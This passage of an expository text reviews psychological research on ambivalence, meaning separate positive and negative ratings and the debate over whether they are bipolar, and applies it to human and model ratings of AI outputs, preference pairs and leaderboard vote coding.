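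Part of the shortfall is probably noise. Answers to the three questions about felt ambivalence were only moderately consistent in the first experiment, which limits how well any formula could predict their average. But some of the shortfall may reflect a difference between having two opposed reactions and being bothered by them. Schneider and Schwarz note that ambivalence becomes more unpleasant when the conflict matters to the person or the person is forced to choose. A rater about to fly to Italy might feel torn over Answer A, while a paid annotator who gave the same two ratings might feel little.

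Priester and Petty then ran two experiments that controlled the reactions rather than only measuring them. They gave 151 students short descriptions of 16 fictional people, using traits such as "loyal", "humorous", "greedy" and "rude", and varied the number of good and bad traits from none to five or seven. All three patterns from the first experiment appeared again. Because the researchers chose the traits, this is good evidence that mixed information causes felt ambivalence. The correlation with felt ambivalence was 0.52 for the gradual threshold model, 0.50 for Thompson and colleagues' index, 0.47 for Kaplan's and 0.42 for the product. The gradual threshold model captures the shape of the relationship better than the simpler formulas, but its predictions are hardly more accurate.

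All of these formulas give the same result if the positive and negative ratings are swapped, but people's feelings are less symmetrical. Across three studies, Snyder and Tormala (2017), in *Valence asymmetries in attitude ambivalence*, found that people with only negative reactions feel more ambivalent than people with only positive ones, which fits the positivity offset. When people have both kinds of reaction, the negativity bias has more influence, and adding a bad point to a favourable opinion raises felt ambivalence faster than adding a good point to an unfavourable one. People therefore feel most torn when their positive reactions somewhat outnumber their negative ones. A mostly excellent answer with one error should feel more conflicting than a mostly bad answer with one useful tip, although every index in the table would give them the same score.

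Gainous found an even weaker link between ratings and direct questions. The Florida survey asked whether the government should provide more services or fewer. Half the sample heard "torn between the two" as an option, and about 24% chose it. In the other half, about 13% volunteered a mixed answer. Gainous computed Thompson and colleagues' index from separate ratings of seven policies, such as childcare for working parents and help for homeless people. The index had a correlation of 0.06 with the "torn" answers and −0.08 with the volunteered answers.

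Some of that gap arises because the questions cover different things. A person can be torn between higher and lower spending but have no mixed feelings about helping homeless people find housing. Gainous therefore looked for another way to judge the measures. In theory, people become ambivalent about welfare when their values or feelings conflict, so a valid measure should be higher for people with such conflicts. The index from separate ratings did best on this test. The predictors explained roughly 30% to 37% of its variation, by an approximate measure, compared with about 17% for volunteered answers and 8% for "torn" ones.

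However, the comparison favours the separate ratings more than it should. The survey used the same split scale and formula to measure one of the strongest predictors, conflicting feelings about poor people and Black people. People who tend to give high numbers to every question would score high on both that predictor and the index. Conflict between values is a fairer test because it came from a different kind of question, and it predicted both the index and the volunteered answers.

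Gainous was struck by how many people gave a policy the top rating on both the positive and the negative question. The share ranged from 2.1% for improving poor people's standard of living to 7.2% for protecting retirement benefits, with access to a good education at 6.8%. Oddly, the two highest figures are for widely popular goals. Some of these people may have misread the negative question, or used it to complain about current conditions.

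### What an index can conceal

Locke and Braun (2009), in *Ambivalence versus Valence*, make a more basic objection to all the formulas. The weaker reaction, *C*, is the dislike for someone who mostly likes a thing and the liking for someone who mostly dislikes it. If nearly everyone in a study leans the same way, an index of ambivalence is little more than a rating of the opposite reaction.

They demonstrated this with 286 American students, who rated how positive and how negative they felt about six activities and reported how often they did them or intended to. Students who were more ambivalent by Thompson and colleagues' index exercised less, ate fewer low-fat meals, gave less blood, drank more and cheated more. These results could be taken to mean that ambivalence holds people back from good behaviour and makes them less restrained about bad behaviour.

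The two ratings suggest a much simpler explanation: when most students leaned one way, the index mostly measured the opposite attitude. Students who leaned in favour of exercise outnumbered those who leaned against it 51 to 1, so the index mostly measured dislike of exercise, and students who disliked exercise did less of it. Students who leaned against cheating outnumbered those who leaned in favour 29 to 1, so the index mostly measured liking for cheating, and students who liked cheating did more of it. For television, the two groups were almost equal in size, and the index did not predict behaviour.

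Locke and Braun's remedy is to leave the ratings uncombined and enter both in a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each one contributes to an outcome:

outcome = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × positive + *b*₂ × negative

The researcher then adds a term for which way each person leans (+1, 0 or −1), followed by that term multiplied by each rating. These products allow a reaction to have a different effect when it is the weaker of the two, which is the distinctive assumption of an ambivalence index. If the products don't improve the prediction, the researcher drops them and draws the simpler conclusion that liking and disliking each have their own effect.

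For the students' behaviour, the products added less than 1% to the explained variation. The full model explained 9 to 37 percentage points more than the index, nearly all of it from the two plain ratings. The index did better at predicting conflicted feelings, where the full model explained only 1 to 13 points more. The products helped predict those feelings at least slightly for five of the six activities. So the formulas capture something about feeling torn, but add little to predictions of behaviour.

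Choosing a different formula would have made little difference in Locke and Braun's data, because Kaplan's index, Thompson and colleagues' index and the gradual threshold model correlated with one another at 0.96 to 1.00.

The warning applies to ratings of AI outputs. Suppose a company finds that users with high ambivalence scores are more likely to cancel their subscriptions. If most users like most answers, the finding may only mean that users who dislike the answers more are more likely to leave. The sum score can mislead in the same way when used alone. Entering the sum and net scores together avoids the problem, because they contain the same information as the two ratings.

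### Robots and staplers

The main argument for using separate scales is that a neutral rating on a single scale can hide mixed reactions. Researchers have long used certain photographs from the International Affective Picture System as neutral images because people rate them near the middle of a bipolar scale. Schneider and Schwarz report that when people rated such pictures on separate positive and negative scales, many provoked both kinds of reaction. The more mixed people's reactions to a picture were, the more aroused they said they felt.

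*Let's not be indifferent about robots* (Stapels and Eyssel, 2021) applied the same approach to technology. Surveys of attitudes toward robots, including a European one with more than 80,000 participants, had used bipolar questions and found averages near the midpoint. Stapels and Eyssel suspected that people had both strong positive and strong negative feelings, since interviewees had hoped for help around the house but feared for their privacy and worried about dependence.

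Stapels and Eyssel first needed something people are indifferent to. In a pilot study, 39 participants rated several words and pictures from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive). The word "robot" averaged 4.03 and the word "stapler" averaged 4.10, and a statistical test confirmed that the two were equivalent within about half a point. The researchers chose words over pictures so that a particular robot's appearance would not affect the answers.

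The main experiment included 45 people, nearly all students, recruited on the campus of Bielefeld University in Germany. Everyone judged both robots and staplers, starting with a nine-point bipolar scale from negative to positive and a second scale, from boring to exciting, that measured arousal. They then answered three questions about conflicting, indecisive and mixed feelings, and rated the positive and negative aspects separately, ignoring one while rating the other. Stapels and Eyssel used Thompson and colleagues' formula to combine the separate ratings.

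| Average rating | Robots | Staplers |
|---|---|---|
| Bipolar scale | 5.89 | 5.80 |
| Ambivalence index | 4.31 | 2.34 |
| Felt ambivalence | 5.70 | 2.99 |
| Arousal | 6.24 | 3.53 |

On the bipolar scale, robots and staplers received statistically equivalent ratings, which here meant that their averages differed by less than one point. Robots scored much higher on every other measure. The results confirmed all four predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance.

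Robots and staplers differed by 1.41 standard deviations on the direct questions about felt ambivalence, but by only 0.50 on the index. A researcher who wanted to distinguish the two with as little effort as possible would have done better with the three direct questions than with the split scale. Gainous reached the opposite conclusion about welfare.

The arousal result is less convincing as a sign of inner conflict, because people would find robots more exciting than staplers even without mixed feelings. The two words were also equivalent on the bipolar scale only on average, so one student could have given robots an 8 and staplers a 4 while another did the reverse. The experiment therefore shows that a neutral average can conceal ambivalence across a group, but not that each ambivalent student chose the midpoint. It also compared only two words in a small sample, and a general opinion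 of robots differs from a reaction to one particular answer.

Stapels and Eyssel recommend splitting items on existing questionnaires in two. For example, a scale from "nice" to "awful" becomes one from "not at all nice" to "very nice" and another from "not at all awful" to "very awful". They add that people may not always need to be told to ignore the negative side when rating the positive, and vice versa. Leaving out that instruction would shorten the questions, which helps when collecting thousands of ratings.

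### Satisfaction and dissatisfaction

*Beyond the bipolar* (2025), a review by researchers in psychology and information systems, extends the argument to customers and users of technology. It proposes separate scales for satisfaction and dissatisfaction, each running from absent to high. Its main example is a restaurant delivery where the food is outstanding but arrives 45 minutes late. A customer might rate their satisfaction with the food 9 out of 10 and their dissatisfaction with the timing 8 out of 10. The review predicts that the satisfaction score would better indicate whether the customer orders again, and the dissatisfaction score would better indicate whether they complain or request a refund.

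If that prediction holds, each rating would have its own effect, which would meet Locke and Braun's standard. The review supports the prediction mainly with research on what makes people satisfied or dissatisfied. Herzberg and colleagues (1959) concluded from interviews with engineers and accountants that poor pay and insecurity make people dissatisfied with their jobs, while recognition and responsibility make them satisfied. Later researchers found a similar split for smartphones, where technical faults cause dissatisfaction and convenience brings satisfaction. For robotic vacuum cleaners, "smartness" contributed to both satisfaction and dissatisfaction, depending on how well it worked.

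Satisfaction and dissatisfaction can have different causes and still lie on one scale. Fair pay could move someone from very dissatisfied to neutral, and recognition could move the same person from neutral to very satisfied. Following the same people over time would give better evidence. The review cites a study by Morrison and colleagues (2023), who tracked the well-being and distress of 351 students for six months. Changes in one accounted for about 21% of the variation in changes in the other. The review calls this relationship weak, but it corresponds to a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.46, which is substantial for two measures of change. The review also acknowledges that Zhao and Tay have defended a single continuum on which people can still report some of both.

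The customer whose delivery was late is judging two things, the food and the timing, and could have rated each on its own bipolar scale. Those two ratings would preserve both the praise and the complaint and show what each was about. Answer A's advice on traffic zones and its advice on permits could be rated separately in the same way. But a company can only ask about features it has thought of in advance, whereas approval and disapproval ratings work for any answer, including one with a fault nobody expected.

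## The case that liking and disliking are opposites

Researchers usually test whether liking and disliking are opposites by looking at the correlation between the two ratings, which should be −1 if they are. Early mood researchers in the 1950s and 1960s expected a correlation near −1 between happiness and sadness. According to *Independence and Bipolarity in the Structure of Current Affect* (Feldman Barrett and Russell, 1998), they instead found that how happy people said they were did not predict how sad they said they were, even at the same moment.

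Some psychologists think these weak correlations come from faults in the measurements rather than from the feelings. Most of their evidence concerns moods, but the same faults could affect any pair of positive and negative ratings, including ratings of a chatbot's answers.

### Errors that make opposites look unrelated

Green, Goldman and Salovey argued in 1993 that two kinds of error made happiness and sadness look less like opposites than they are. Random error, such as when people misread a question or pick a number carelessly, pulls any correlation toward zero. The other kind comes from a person's habits in answering every question, such as agreeing with whatever the survey says. People with this habit give high ratings for both happiness and sadness, while people more reluctant to agree give low ratings for both, which pushes the correlation in a positive direction.

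Together, the two errors can hide almost all of a strong relationship. Suppose that the differences between people's ratings are 50% true attitude, 20% response habit and 30% noise, and that each person's habit affects both ratings equally. If the true attitudes have a correlation of −0.90, the ratings will have a correlation of

0.50 × (−0.90) + 0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 = −0.25

The habit counts in full because it is identical in the two ratings, and the noise drops out because it is unrelated between them. A researcher who saw only the −0.25 might conclude that liking and disliking are barely related. The sum score is distorted most because it includes the habit twice. In this example, true attitudes would account for only about 7% of its variation.

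Green and colleagues addressed this by asking about the same feelings in several formats. Feldman Barrett and Russell followed their design, asking people to rate adjectives from "not at all" to "extremely" and to say how far they agreed with statements about their feelings. Confirmatory factor analysis then treats what a person's answers share across formats as the feeling itself, and the rest as error.

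If each format brings out a different habit, liking in one format and liking in another share only the true attitude, so their correlation in the invented example is 0.50. Liking in one format and disliking in another have a correlation of 0.50 × (−0.90), or −0.45. Dividing −0.45 by 0.50 recovers the true correlation of −0.90.

In Green and colleagues' most dramatic example, the correlation between happiness and sadness went from −0.25 to −0.84 after correction. Feldman Barrett and Russell found a correlation of −0.92 between pleasant and unpleasant feelings in a preliminary study of 129 people. Green and Citrin (1994) extended the argument to political attitudes. In a chapter on ambivalence in politics, Lavine counts Green and Citrin among the many researchers who treat liking and disliking as opposites, an assumption he rejects.

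The corrected figures are accurate only if the assumptions about the habit are right. If people who favour high numbers do so in every format, the same division gives −0.25 / 0.70, or −0.36, and the correction recovers little of the true relationship. The correction can also remove too much. Someone who really does both like and dislike a lot of things gives the same answers as someone who says yes to everything, so a model that removes the habit may also remove some real ambivalence.

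### Words with something else in common

The wording of a questionnaire can also affect whether positive and negative feelings appear independent. Much of the evidence that they are independent came from the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), which measures states like enthusiasm on its positive scale and states like nervousness on its negative scale. These states differ in pleasantness, but they all involve high activation, meaning that the person is stirred up rather than calm or sluggish.

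Let *x* be pleasantness and *y* be activation, and suppose they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The positive scale then measures *x* + *y* and the negative scale measures −*x* + *y*. The covariance of the two scales is the variance of *y* minus the variance of *x*, which is zero. The scales would therefore be uncorrelated, even though pleasantness and unpleasantness are exact opposites in this example.

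In practice the PANAS scales are not quite that independent. In *The Phoenix of Bipolarity*, Russell and Carroll (1999) cite correlations between −0.43 and −0.58 after correction for error. In *On the Dimensional and Hierarchical Structure of Affect*, Tellegen, Watson and Clark, who developed the questionnaire, reject Green and colleagues' conclusion about the PANAS dimensions. But they are close to their critics on the main point, since they agree that happiness and sadness largely form one bipolar dimension.

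A company could make the same mistake by asking raters how thrilled and how outraged they are by an answer. Excitable raters would tend to give higher scores on both questions than calm raters. Simply asking how much they like and dislike the answer is less likely to cause this problem.

### Why opposites need not have a correlation of −1

Russell and Carroll (1999), in *On the bipolarity of positive and negative affect*, argued that a correlation of −1 was often the wrong benchmark. Suppose each person is at one point on a line from very sad to very happy, with neutral in the middle. A happiness rating measures how far above neutral a person is, and is zero for everyone else. A sadness rating does the same for distance below neutral. Nobody can score above zero on both, so happiness and sadness are mutually exclusive.

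On a graph with happiness on one axis and sadness on the other, the points for these people form an L, with happy people along the happiness axis, sad people along the sadness axis, and no one in between. A correlation measures how well a straight line fits the points, and a straight line fits an L badly.

The exact figure is easy to work out if people's positions follow a bell curve centred on neutral with a standard deviation of 1. Each rating then has an average of 1/√(2π), about 0.40, and a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π), about 0.34. One of the two ratings is always zero, so their product is too, and the covariance is 0 − 0.40², about −0.16. Dividing by the variance gives −0.467, the strongest negative correlation that perfect opposites can show under these conditions, even without measurement error.

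Carroll's doctoral thesis, *The psychometrics of a bipolar valence activation model of self-reported affect* (2000), applied this reasoning to judgements of happy and sad, and of hot and cold, which nobody doubts are opposites. The bipolar model had strong support for both pairs.

Dividing the line in other ways gives different correlations. Barchard, Carroll and colleagues simulated several of these divisions in *Supplement A* to a 2024 paper on testing bipolarity. Every row below describes perfect opposites with no measurement error.

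| What the two ratings cover | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Each covers the whole line | −1 |
| Each covers 80%, so they overlap in the middle | −0.88 |
| Each covers half | −0.47 |
| One covers 90% and the other covers 10% | −0.36 |
| Each covers 40%, with a gap in the middle | −0.33 |
| Each covers 20%, with a larger gap | −0.13 |

The last three rows are plausible for AI outputs. If raters like nine answers in ten and dislike the rest, approval and disapproval could be strict opposites and still have a correlation of only −0.36. If raters have no real feelings about most answers, the correlation could be −0.13.

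Averages can mislead even more. Russell and Carroll point out that when people's feelings are averaged over time, any correlation between the positive and negative averages is compatible with bipolarity. The same applies to averages over many answers. Suppose one rater loves half the answers, giving each 8 for approval and 0 for disapproval, and hates the rest, giving each the reverse. A milder rater does the same with 2s and 0s. The first rater averages 4 on both scales and the second averages 1 on both, so average approval and disapproval rise together across raters, even though neither rater had a mixed reaction to any answer.

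This weakens one piece of evidence for separate reactions, the correlation of −0.12 that Pierce and colleagues found between people's average positivity and average negativity for surprised faces and other ambiguous items. Their other measure, the lower of the two ratings a person gave the same item, does not have this problem.

Rafaeli and Revelle (2006), in *A premature consensus*, tried to avoid the question of benchmarks. They reasoned that if sad is the opposite of happy, no other word should correlate more negatively with happy. They used 3,896 students' ratings of their current mood on about 70 words, collected over nine years. Happy and sad had a correlation of −0.23, and 15 other words correlated more negatively with happy. On a circular map of moods, where opposites should be 180 degrees apart, happy and sad were about 120 degrees apart. Active and inactive were true opposites on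 the same map.

A habit of agreeing can't easily explain this, because it should weaken every pair of opposites. A more likely explanation is that very few of the students felt sad, which would weaken that word's correlations in particular. But when Rafaeli and Revelle used a type of correlation that allows for such uneven answers, 13 words were still more opposed to "happy" than "sad" was. Another weakness of their data is that everyone answered on a single four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much", and people interpret such scales differently.

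### How people read the scale

A scale from "not happy" to "happy" seems to start at zero happiness. To test whether people read it that way, Carroll and Russell (1998) showed them a seven-point version labeled only at the ends and asked them to label the five points in between. Larsen and colleagues report that every participant put a negative emotion, such as "sad" or "bad", at the lowest of the five. Most put "neutral" near the middle of the scale.

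People who read a scale this way will seem to have mixed feelings when they have none. Someone in a neutral mood would choose the middle of both the happiness and sadness scales, and a researcher would record moderate happiness and moderate sadness. The same could happen with Answer B, the dull but correct advice on car rental. A rater who takes 0 on the approval scale to mean "I hated it" might give the answer 5 for both approval and disapproval. The sum score would then be 10 instead of 4, wrongly suggesting that a bored rater was ambivalent.

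Segura and González-Romá (2003), in *How Do Respondents Construe Ambiguous Response Formats of Affect Items?*, found the same tendency with a different method. They used statistical models to locate each response option on the underlying dimension for two pairs of words, "relaxed" and "tense", and "optimistic" and "pessimistic". In four samples of 142 to 1,150 people, respondents treated the scales as bipolar. How people read a scale may also depend on the word. Russell and Carroll cite an analysis by Watson and Tellegen in which the same response format worked as a bipolar scale for "happy" but as a unipolar one for "sad".

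The numbers on a scale can change its meaning. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) describes an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues (1991) in which people answered a question on a scale from 0 to 10 or from −5 to +5, with the same words at each end. People chose the lower half less often when it had negative numbers, because they took the bottom of the scale to mean the opposite of the quality in question, not just its absence.

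Jo and colleagues then tested whether language models are sensitive to the same change. They had five models score news sentences for political leaning, film reviews for sentiment and online comments for toxicity, using 16 scales. When the researchers divided each scale into low, middle and high thirds, switching between a signed scale (such as −5 to +5) and an unsigned one (such as 0 to 10) moved 20.3% of the texts into a different third.

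Toxicity scores changed the most. Toxicity was also the only unipolar quality of the three, since a comment can't have less than no toxicity. On the signed scales, the models seemed to use 0 for "not toxic", which left only the upper half of the scale for toxic comments. A mildly toxic comment with a score of +2 out of 5 would then fall in the top third of the whole scale. Jo and colleagues cannot be sure that this is why toxicity scores changed the most, because they tested only one unipolar quality. Models' scores are also weak evidence about human raters, but many developers use models as raters too. The researchers advise using only non-negative numbers for a unipolar quality, with the lowest meaning that the quality is absent, and this advice suits both human and model raters.

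Carroll and Russell's remedy was to split each question into two steps. They first asked people whether they felt happy, and only those who said yes rated how happy they were, from "slightly" to "extremely". They asked about sadness in the same way. A substantial share of participants had reported both feelings on conventional scales, but only 11% did with the two-step format.

### A film, a move and a graduation

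Larsen and colleagues adopted the stricter format but used it to argue against the theory it was meant to support. They agreed that people are usually either happy or sad, so they looked for occasions likely to produce both. One was the film *Life Is Beautiful*, a comedy about a father protecting his son in a concentration camp. They surveyed 177 people at a cinema in Ohio, some on the way in and others on the way out. They also surveyed first-year students handing in their dormitory keys and new graduates returning their caps and gowns, and compared each group with similar students on an ordinary day.

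| Occasion | Happy and sad beforehand or on an ordinary day | Happy and sad afterwards or on the day itself |
|---|---|---|
| Film | 10% | 44% |
| Moving out | 16% | 54% |
| Graduation | 20% | 50% |

If people had become careless or more inclined to say yes, they should also have reported more of other contradictory pairs of feelings, but they did not. After the film, for example, 12% said they were both calm and tense, compared with 9% before it, and the share who said they were both relaxed and stressed fell from 19% to 9%. This is strong evidence that the increase in people feeling both happy and sad was a real response to the occasion.

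The exact percentages are less reliable because they changed with the order of the questions. After the film, 54% reported both feelings if the question about sadness came first, but only 35% did if the question about happiness came first. At graduation the order had the opposite effect, with 64% reporting both when happiness came first and 36% when sadness did. Some contradictory pairs were also common on ordinary days, even with the strict format. Of the students surveyed in November, 38% said they were both relaxed and stressed.

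Another possibility is that people didn't feel happy and sad at the same time. A graduate might have thought of the degree when asked about happiness and of departing friends when asked about sadness. Larsen and colleagues reply that people also have reasons for both feelings in ordinary life, so these questions should produce mixed reports every day. That isn't decisive, because a graduation gives people many more such reasons than an ordinary day does. The later experiments with the evaluative space grid are a better answer, because people in them reported both reactions at the same instant.

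The result closest to rating an AI output got little attention. The cinema survey also asked people whether they were pleased and whether they were displeased. Only 6% reported both before the film, and 8% did afterwards. Larsen and colleagues suggest that people may have used these words to judge the film instead of describing their mood. If so, very few viewers had a mixed opinion of the film, even though 44% felt both happy and sad after it. A sad story can be very good, and a rater can be moved by a chatbot's poem about grief without disliking anything about it.

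However, Russell and Feldman Barrett, the leading defenders of bipolarity, distinguished emotional states from reactions to particular things, and accepted that the reactions could have separate positive and negative sides. A judgement of a chatbot's answer is such a reaction, so the dispute over happiness and sadness can't settle whether raters have mixed reactions to AI outputs, although its lessons about measurement still apply.

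### Mixed answers from a single line

Some researchers argue that one dimension can produce mixed answers without any error. The idea goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, whose *Attitudes Can Be Measured* placed opinions on a line from most strongly in favour of something to most strongly against it, with a neutral zone in between. Unfolding models add the assumption that people agree with statements close to their own position on the line and reject those too far away in either direction.

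Suppose that four statements about an AI answer are at these positions on the line:

- −3: "This answer is useless."
- −1: "This answer has some problems."
- +1: "This answer has some good points."
- +3: "This answer is excellent."

If raters accept any statement within 1.5 points of their own view, a rater at +3 agrees only that the answer is excellent, and a rater at −3 agrees only that it is useless. A rater at 0 agrees both that it has some problems and that it has some good points. The same people therefore endorse the mild praise and the mild criticism, so the two statements correlate positively. A researcher using conventional methods could easily conclude that praise and criticism are separate dimensions, even though each rater has one position on a single line.

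The psychometrician Joshua McGrane has used an unfolding model to argue that ambivalent answers fit a bipolar dimension, because people near the middle should give them. This explains lukewarm answers well, but strong mixed reactions less well, since no position on the line is close to both "useless" and "excellent". The model also does not help a company tell Answer A from Answer B, since it could fit everyone's responses and still place a torn rater and a bored one at the same point.

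*Testing bipolarity* (Barchard, Carroll, Reynolds and Russell, 2024) also treats mixed answers as compatible with a single dimension. It drops Russell and Carroll's 1999 requirement that opposites exclude each other, because the ranges that two words cover can overlap. Lukewarm water might be both slightly warm and slightly cool. The paper concludes that neither a weak correlation between two feelings nor the number of people who report both can show whether they are opposites. It recommends methods designed for censored data, in which a zero might stand for any position beyond the end of the scale.

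Overlap between the words "happy" and "sad" might explain part of the cinema result. Larsen and colleagues counted people as feeling both if they reported at least slight happiness and at least slight sadness. The audience was less happy and much sadder on the way out, so more people may have been near the middle of a single line, where both words apply. The graduation result is harder to explain this way, because graduates were both happier and sadder on average than students on an ordinary day. If happiness and sadness lie on a single line, that could happen only if the day made some students happier and others sadder.

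Mattek and colleagues, in *A Mathematical Model Captures the Structure of Subjective Affect*, tried to reconcile the two sides. Some researchers ask people to rate how good or bad something is and how arousing it is, while others ask for separate ratings of positivity and negativity. Mattek and colleagues reproduced the typical pattern for each method and argued that both patterns depend on how ambiguous the thing being rated is. Their model is a triangle in which things that provoke a strong reaction can be anywhere from clear-cut to thoroughly mixed, but this range narrows as the reaction gets weaker. The model accounted for more than 90% of the variation in ratings, compared with about 60% for the alternatives, without extra parameters.

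The model describes ratings, so it doesn't show whether one system or two produced them. But it does suggest that a second rating would be most useful for answers that provoke strong reactions. Many chatbot answers, such as a unit conversion or a reworded email, provoke hardly any reaction, so they leave little room for ambivalence. There is much more room for it when a medical answer is very helpful on one point and dangerous on another.

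### Counting mixed reactions without inflating them

Replication Index's *The Relationship between Positive Affect and Negative Affect* (2023) still describes the theoretical question as unresolved. For someone designing a feedback form, it matters more how many of the apparently mixed reactions are real. The rate of happiness together with sadness reached about 50% on unusually emotional occasions, but with the strict format it was between 10% and 20% at other times. If mixed reactions to AI outputs are about as rare, a modest error rate could produce more false cases than true ones.

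Suppose 10% of raters have a truly mixed reaction to an answer, and 15% of the rest only seem to because they misread the scale or like to choose high numbers. The company would count 23.5% of its raters as ambivalent, but more than half of that group would not actually have mixed reactions.

The two-step format should reduce these errors. A form could ask, "Is there anything you like about this answer?" and show the scale only to raters who say yes, then do the same for dislike. A bored rater could say no twice instead of choosing two midpoints. The wording needs some care because "anything" encourages raters to look for small faults.

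It would also help to count raters as ambivalent only if they go above the midpoint on both scales. A rater who treats the two scales as one line, with neutral at 5, can give an answer 5 for approval and 5 for disapproval, or 7 and 3, but not 8 and 8. This rule would miss some mild ambivalence but exclude most of the people who are merely lukewarm. It would still include people who choose high numbers for everything, and the company would need to see how they rate other answers to identify them.

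## What a single preference score leaves out

Mixed reactions to AI answers may be uncommon, but most feedback forms don't record them when they occur. A rater who compares two answers may both like and dislike each of them, which makes four reactions. She merges her approval and disapproval of each answer into an overall impression, then picks the answer she prefers, and the form stores only that choice.

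### From four ratings to one choice

If approval and disapproval of two outputs are each rated in whole numbers from 0 to 10, there are 11⁴, or 14,641, possible sets of four ratings. Merging the ratings by subtracting disapproval from approval gives each output a net score with 21 possible values, so there are 441 possible pairs of net scores. Choosing the preferred output leaves only two possible results, or three if the form allows ties. These counts exaggerate the practical loss, since many of the combinations are rare and people's ratings contain errors. But merging and choosing lose different information, as three invented pairs show.

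| Pair | Answer 1 (approval, disapproval) | Answer 2 (approval, disapproval) | Net scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both excellent | 9, 1 | 8, 2 | 8 and 6 |
| Both dreadful | 2, 8 | 1, 9 | −6 and −8 |
| One mixed, one dull | 9, 8 | 2, 3 | 1 and −1 |

Answer 1's net score is two points higher in every row. If we use the net scores as Bradley–Terry scores, the model predicts an 88% chance that a rater picks Answer 1 in each of the three pairs. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so the prediction is the same for the excellent pair and the dreadful pair, even though both scores are 14 points lower in the dreadful pair.

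A choice between two answers doesn't record how good they are overall, so the excellent and dreadful pairs look the same. Merging approval and disapproval into one score hides the mix of good and bad within each answer, so the net scores in the last row don't show that one answer is mixed and the other dull.

Leaderboards set the missing absolute level of their scores by convention. To compare scores over time, Chatbot Arena's operators, then called LMArena, fixed an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 and scored every other model relative to it. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard that fixes Llama 4 Maverick at 1000. Neither number means that the model's answers are good. The choice of pairs also limits what a reward model can learn. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if the rejected responses are all obviously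 bad, the model may learn crude preferences about format or refusals but nothing subtle about truthfulness.

A single preference score doesn't record how good the two responses are overall, which can affect training as well as interpretation. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had AI judges score responses from 0 to 9, built preference pairs from the scores, and trained a language model directly on the pairs. The best pairs had a gap of two or three points and high scores overall. A pair scored 9 and 7 is therefore a better training example than a pair scored 3 and 1, although a rater who only chose the better response would make the same choice in both. Better selection of pairs raised the average benchmark score by 2.46 points, but that figure combines the benefit of high scores with those of choosing the right gap and mixing responses from different models. Since the scores came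 from AI judges, the experiment doesn't show that human ratings would be consistent enough to select pairs this way.

### How raters settle a mixed reaction

No common feedback form asks raters how they merged the good and the bad. The studies with the evaluative space grid suggest that subtraction is a fair approximation on average, but individual raters may weigh the two sides differently. A simple way to represent this is

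overall impression = approval − *w* × disapproval

where *w* is the weight a rater gives to what she dislikes. The rater in the car-rental example gave Answer A an 8 on both scales and Answer B a 2 on both.

| Weight on disapproval (*w*) | Answer A | Answer B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 1.5 | −4 | −1 | B |

Her reactions to the answers are the same in every row, but her choice changes. A developer who sees that she picked Answer B can't tell whether she saw little merit in Answer A or saw a lot but decided the permit error outweighed it.

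The weight of each reaction may depend on how emotional it is. Rocklage and Fazio tested this in *On the dominance of attitude emotionality* with 182 students and nearly 50 things that people often have mixed feelings about, such as skydiving, chocolate cookies and cough syrup. Each student chose several adjectives to describe each thing and marked the one that fitted best. Later, the students saw the name of each thing and pressed a key for "positive" or "negative" as quickly as they could. Other people had already rated how extreme and how emotional each adjective was. For instance, "perfect" and "magnificent" are about equally positive, but "magnificent" is much more emotional.

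Students used both positive and negative adjectives in 33% of cases. Their verdict then tended to match the side with more adjectives, and the side with more extreme ones. The more emotional side also had a small advantage after the researchers controlled for number and extremity, though it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). For a student otherwise equally likely to give a positive or negative verdict, one extra positive adjective would raise the chance of a positive verdict to about 65%, while one extra point of positive emotion on a scale from 0 to 9 would raise it to only about 52%.

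More strikingly, in 31% of the mixed cases, a student's quick verdict contradicted the adjective that the same student had called the best description. The chance of a contradiction was about 50% when that adjective was positive but unemotional, compared with 30% when it was negative and equally unemotional. This could matter for chatbots, because people often praise a good answer in unemotional words like "useful". A rater might sincerely describe Answer A as useful and still reject it a moment later because the thought of a fine annoys her.

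The students were judging familiar things under time pressure, and raters usually have longer to read and decide. But Rocklage and Fazio had earlier found a similar pattern in Amazon reviews, whose writers could take as long as they liked. Among reviews that contained both praise and criticism, those whose praise was more emotional tended to have higher star ratings.

### When voters reject both answers

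Chatbot Arena's "tie" and "both are bad" buttons recover some of the information that a forced choice loses. Chen and colleagues analysed nearly 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and found that 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", so voters declined to name a winner more than a third of the time. "Both are bad" votes depend on voters' standards, which rose over the period, but they do distinguish a pair of bad answers from a pair of good ones.

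Scale AI's Showdown goes further than Arena by offering "both good" and "both bad" as separate buttons, but this distinction can be lost when analysts code the votes. Showdown's ranking data allow only three values: 1 if the first model wins, 0 if the second wins, and 0.5 for a tie. "Both good" and "both bad" must therefore both be recorded as 0.5, which counts as half a win for each model.

*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes a platform that compares AI agents carrying out tasks on a computer and lets users declare both results unacceptable. The platform stores that judgement under its own label but treats it as a tie in the ratings, "because it carries no preference between the two". This is sensible if the only purpose is to rank the agents.

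Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, part of a database of AI measurements, scores Arena votes differently. A win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5, but "both bad" counts as 0, the same as a loss. This choice can change a model's results considerably. If a model wins 40 of 100 comparisons, loses 20, ties 20 and gets "both bad" in the other 20, its average is 0.50 under this scoring, but would be 0.60 if "both bad" counted as 0.5.

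Counting rejections as zero gives a model no credit for an answer the voter found unacceptable, but a zero could then mean either that the model lost to an excellent answer or that both models failed. LMArena's release of 140,000 conversations avoids this ambiguity by keeping "tie" and "both_bad" as separate labels, so researchers can decide how to treat them.

More elaborate ranking formulas do not recover the absolute quality of the models either. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that include ties. One assumes that a judge declares a tie when two scores differ by less than a threshold. The other uses a different equation, but both make a tie more likely as the scores get closer. Both would therefore predict the same rate of ties for two equally excellent models as for two equally terrible ones.

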